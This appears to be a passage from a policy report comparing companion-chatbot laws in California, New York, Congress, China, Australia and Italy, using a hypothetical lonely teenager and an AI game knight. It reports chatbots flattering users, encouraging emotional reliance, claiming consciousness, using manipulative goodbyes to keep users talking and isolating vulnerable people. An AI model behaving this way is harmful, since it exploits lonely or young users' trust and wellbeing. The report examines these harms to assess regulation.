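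An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them, and to undergo regular outside audits. Both requirements were removed before the bill passed. Common Sense Media and another child-safety group withdrew their support because of "industry-friendly exemptions", ArcaMax reported, while the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill.

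Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same week (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have kept children from any companion that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. No company can completely rule out such replies, so the bill could have amounted to a ban for minors, which was Newsom's main objection.

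### The children's laws of 2026

Eleven months later, Newsom signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, supported the law. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion, including the exemption for game characters, but its requirements for children go much further.

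The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, companies must either determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections. By default, children will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging breaks. Researchers recorded similar behaviours in Replika screenshots and chat logs involving delusions.

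Under the text, if the danger of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher omits the second option, writing that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company must try to tell a parent if it learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

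Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Glimpse.AI, which has seven staff, will not need an audit before then, and Character.AI's new owner probably won't either. For the first three years, the audits will mainly cover large companies such as OpenAI and Google, and will not cover most companies that specialize in companions.

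SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors. The deletion has no separate start date, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duties begin. Unless lawmakers correct this, children will have fewer protections under the companion law during those six months than they have now, although the suicide protocol will still apply.

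The first of New York's two laws, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their feelings and keep up a conversation about personal matters. Companies must remind users of any age at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and must refer them to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts.

The second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the first in place. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, including general-purpose assistants. It bars companies from providing 12 kinds of "unsafe" features to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and a court can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm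 it trained on that data.

Some of the 12 prohibited behaviors are dangerous, such as promoting self-harm, having sexual conversations or encouraging a child to keep secrets. Others make up much of how a chatbot plays a character. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is alive or feels human emotions. It may not offer personal opinions or ask about the user's emotions unprompted. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

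### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go furthest. As introduced, it would require companies to verify the age of every chatbot user and bar minors from AI companions. Chatbots would have to state at regular intervals that they are not human. Companies could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 if they knowingly offered minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct, or offered anyone chatbots that encourage suicide.

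The bill is still a proposal, and it competes with others. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which focuses on child safety, privacy and more control for parents (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Later that month the House of Representatives overwhelmingly approved a package on children's online safety (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators called the House package "toothless", and in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In late October, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

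States can also act without a special chatbot law. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. These laws apply whatever a company calls its product, but a state can usually use them only after the product is on the market.

### China, Australia and Italy

China's rules on human-like interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Work assistants, educational tools and services that answer factual questions are not covered unless they provide such interaction.

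Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Companies also may not cater excessively to users of any age or encourage emotional dependence. If a user shows signs of dependence, the company must remind them that the content is AI-generated and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they have been talking. If a user's life seems to be in danger, the company must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. When a user wants to leave, the company must end the service without prolonging the conversation to keep them. This rule would apply to the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

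Companies must send the authorities a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The fines are low, at most about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service. The same rules forbid content that promotes "historical nihilism" or violates "socialist core values", so the required safety systems also serve as political censorship.

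Australia's rules depend on the material a chatbot can produce. Since 9 March 2026, industry codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner have required services, including companion chatbots, to keep children away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services that can generate such material must check users' ages, and companies that break the codes can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do much less to address a chatbot character that says nothing explicit but persuades a child to stop seeing friends.

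In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million under data protection law, which applies whether or not a chatbot is a companion. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no effective way of keeping children out, even though it said they were not allowed. The authority also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model. The fine came more than two years after the authority's emergency order, but the authority did not have to prove that Replika had harmed anyone.

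### What developers test for

Developers also have their own risk categories. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests. The tests check whether ChatGPT's replies encourage unhealthy attachment or support the user's relationships with other people. In deliberately difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. However, OpenAI wrote that standard, and the tests don't measure whether users became less dependent.

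Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which the company must consider stronger safeguards. The manipulation threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. It was not written for companion chatbots. A character that makes one lonely teenager more isolated falls far below the threshold, and this harm can occur without anyone misusing the model.

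OpenAI's category is much more relevant to companion use, and it applies to the company's models whatever use they are sold for. But both companies can change their categories at any time, and neither company's categories bind a small firm that builds characters on someone else's model.

### What triggers a duty

A trigger based on function is the most direct answer to misleading labels, and it applies from the first day, before anyone is hurt. But it is hard to define which chatbots it should cover. California's definition of a companion is broad enough to cover most assistants. China's is narrower, and a company could try to avoid it by calling its product a study helper. Companies also have an incentive to influence these definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google and others have sought state laws that exempt some of their main products.

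Age is simpler to define, and minors clearly need protection. But rules for minors do nothing for adults such as Jonathan Gavalas and Thongbue Wongbandue, and a user's risk doesn't drop when they turn 18. China is unusual in also having rules for elderly users, which require companies to give them guidance on healthy use and respond promptly when they ask for help.

Observed distress is the only trigger based on what is happening to a particular person. It covers adults and people who became ill long after signing up. But it usually comes late, and it depends on software detecting the danger. Chatbots did badly in tests when teenagers only hinted at suicide, and a character may have been isolating someone for months before the person says anything a filter would detect.

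A trigger based on the number of users directs attention to the products that could harm the most people, but it can miss smaller apps that pose a greater risk to each user. An app with a million users that seriously harms one in 100,000 would harm 10 people. An app with 50,000 users that seriously harms one in 5,000 would also harm 10, although each user faces 20 times the risk. China partly avoids this problem by also requiring an assessment before launch, while California's audit exemption does not avoid it because it depends on revenue.

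### A lonely teenager and a fantasy knight

Suppose Sam, a lonely 15-year-old, plays a fantasy game in which an AI knight can talk about anything. After a few weeks of quests, Sam tells the knight about having no friends at school. Later, Sam mentions wanting to die. The table shows the main duties at each stage, assuming the company knows Sam's age.

| Rule | Playing the quest | Confiding about loneliness | Mentioning suicide |
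|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | AI notice, reminders every three hours | Nothing new | Crisis referral |
| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Time limits, no memory by default | Knight must not encourage reliance | Crisis referral, then a parent alert or crisis-line connection if danger is imminent |
| New York (from January 2027) | Knight must not seem alive or have feelings | Knight must not use the confession in later sessions | Crisis referral if the knight counts as a companion under the first law |
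| GUARD Act (proposed) | No access if the knight counts as a companion | No access | No access |
| China | Probably nothing under the companion rules | Minor mode, if the knight now provides ongoing emotional interaction | Company contacts Sam's guardian |
| Australia | Age check if the knight can produce restricted material | Nothing new | Knight must not encourage self-harm |

Under the EU AI Act, the company would probably have to tell Sam only that the knight was an AI. Italy's authority would look at how the company used Sam's messages. If the knight ran on an OpenAI model, the reliance tests might have made its replies safer, though the game's instructions could undo some of that improvement.

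In California, the knight becomes exempt if the company limits it to talking about the game. The law then doesn't require a crisis referral whatever Sam types, so the knight could answer a message about suicide with a line about dragons and still comply. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting game characters only if the game itself recognises such messages and shows a crisis resource.

Sam's confession of loneliness turns the game into emotional support, but it triggers surprisingly few legal requirements. Only New York restricts how the knight can use the information, and its rule could backfire. The knight may not use personal or mental health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. The law has no explicit exception for safety, so if Sam mentioned suicide on Monday and wrote "I'm coming home to you" on Tuesday, the knight would apparently have to respond to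 the second message without considering the first. Sewell Setzer's last exchange with Dany was similar. California's ban on memory avoids this problem because it exempts information needed for a child's safety.

### What stricter rules cost

Checking children's ages means checking adults' ages too. New York will accept a user's word only if they say they are a minor, so adults who want a character with feelings will have to prove their age. To protect privacy, companies must delete the information immediately after the check. They must also offer more than one method, including one that does not need government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. California will rely mainly on an age signal from the user's phone or app store, which requires less new data but is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device.

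Companies can avoid age checks in California by treating every user as a child. Adults would then have a one-hour session limit and a character that forgot them every day, until the company knew their age. Many people would find that absurd in a product they had paid for. It would also spoil long stories, because the character wouldn't remember what had happened on earlier days.

New York's rules are harder on fiction. Children read novels about characters who are alive, afraid and in love, and nobody thinks the publisher is deceiving them. A character that replies and remembers the reader is a greater risk than a printed one, but that is a stronger reason to restrict romance, secrecy and claims to be real outside the story than to stop a knight from saying he is frightened of a dragon. American courts have not settled how far free-speech rights protect a chatbot character's words, so companies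 may well challenge this part of the law.

Business groups say the damage would extend beyond fiction. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council argues that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively keep minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The final law doesn't ban those tools, but some companies may find it easier to exclude minors than to remove every hint of an opinion or a feeling. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and fears that differing laws will complicate compliance without protecting children. This argument serves companies that lobby against strong rules, but differing laws do burden a firm of seven people more than they burden Google.

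Some users would lose support they value. California forbids encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot emotionally, but a chatbot may still comfort the child. The GUARD Act would take companion chatbots away from all minors, including those with nobody else to talk to, and some minors would turn to services that ignore the law. The change could also be abrupt. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have only about two months to prepare between the signing and the start date. Replika's users reacted badly when their companions changed overnight, and none of the American laws requires companies to phase companions out gradually.

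Crisis interventions can also go wrong, partly because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a service has a million child users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in danger in a given week, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate of suicidal chats. If a filter detects 90% of these children and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce:

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 correct alerts

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alerts

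Only about one alert in eight would be correct. Showing a helpline number to the other seven children does limited harm, although Eom's interviewees felt stigmatised by such messages. Calling their parents is more serious, because a child may have told the chatbot about abuse at home, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it. California lets a company skip the alert if it could put the child at risk of serious harm, but the company may not know enough about the family to judge. A person could review alerts before anyone calls a parent, but then strangers would be reading children's most private messages.

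### Whether any rule has reduced harm

No published study shows that any of these rules has reduced suicide, self-harm, delusions or sexual exploitation. Most are too new to have been studied. China's have been in force for less than five months and Australia's for less than nine, and companies will not send their first reports under California's rules until July 2027. Those reports will include the number of referrals but not what happened to the people referred.

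The closest thing to evidence that these rules reduce harm is the fall in harassment complaints about Replika at about the time of Italy's emergency order. But Luka restricted sexual features for users everywhere, so the order may not have been the reason, and fewer complaints in app reviews do not establish that harm fell. Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia shows only that the product became less available there, and its users may have moved to a worse one.

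State self-harm statistics probably won't settle the question either. If 8% of teenagers use companion apps, as in the Australian survey, and a law cuts the risk among them by a tenth, self-harm among all teenagers would fall by about 0.8%, assuming users and non-users started with the same risk. Ordinary year-to-year changes would hide a drop that small. Researchers would have a better chance with the companies' records, especially in the first half of 2027, when New York's new rules will apply but most of California's won't. They could compare how often teenagers in the two states talk to characters late at night, receive sexual messages or express suicidal thoughts, before and after each law starts. None of the laws requires companies to give researchers that data.
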